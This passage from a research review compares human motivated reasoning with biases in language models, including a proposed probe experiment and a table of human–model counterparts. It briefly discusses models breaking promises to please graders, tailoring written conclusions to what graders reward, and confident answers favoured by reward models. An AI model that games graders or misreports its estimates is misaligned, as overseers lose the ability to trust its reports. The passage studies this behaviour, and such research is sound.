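These results count against using such models as stand-ins for survey participants. They are weaker evidence on whether models can engage in motivated reasoning, because a model without a party has no obvious side to defend. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in one of the studies and still found no match. But they cite studies by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which assigned identities or roles did bias models in similar ways. None of the four original studies paid people for accuracy, so we can't learn from the rerun how payment would affect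 a model's bias.

### Motives or only outputs

A model that answers as a loyal Republican can produce biased text by predicting what such a person would write, without having any motive of its own. In that case, "motivated reasoning" describes the output but not the process that produced it.

Xi and colleagues' probes give some reason to speak of a model's internal estimates, and Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to speak of its aims. But a model that breaks a promise to please a grader is choosing an action, much as Thaler's paid senders did when they sent false messages while knowing the truth. Written reasoning that rationalizes an answer doesn't settle whether the model's reasoning is motivated either, since the hidden influence may be something the model treats as evidence.

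A direct test would check whether a model's aim changes its internal estimate of what is true. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward the conclusion that a drug works, and teach another copy that they reward the conclusion that it doesn't. Both copies would then read the same trial data, and researchers would use a probe to measure each copy's internal estimate of how likely the drug is to work. If only the written conclusions differed, the model would be tailoring its report. If the internal estimates differed too, this would look more like motivated reasoning. The researchers would also have to rule out that the model had inferred something about the drug from the graders' preference. Højmark and colleagues met this problem in their early experiments and reduced it by giving another authority the opposite preference.

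### Which human results have counterparts

| Result in people | Nearest result in models | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for seeming truthful encourages false messages | Reward models favor high stated confidence, even on bad answers | Close: both reward how an answer looks |
| Payment for one judgement makes another worse | Rewarding only confidence destroys accuracy | Similar result, different cause |
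| A sound payment rule produces false reports | A proper score produces extreme forecasts under GRPO | Loose: the errors go in opposite directions |
| Larger bonuses increase effort but often not accuracy | Promised money does not change accuracy | Loose: no sign that models try harder for money |
| Partisans favor answers that suit their side | Models with assigned identities show similar bias | Uncertain: may be imitation |
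| Memories of bad news fade | None established | |
| Anxiety accompanies wishful thinking | None established | |

Engelmann and colleagues explain wishful thinking as relief from fear, and they found more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. Their explanation applies to models only if models have a counterpart to anxiety, and none has been established. Models are also overconfident on hard questions, but a reward that never penalizes confident errors can explain that without fear. A model can write that it is anxious, but that doesn't show it has such a state. To establish a counterpart, researchers would need to find an internal signal that rises when an outcome threatens the model, then show that suppressing the signal makes the model's estimate of that outcome more accurate.
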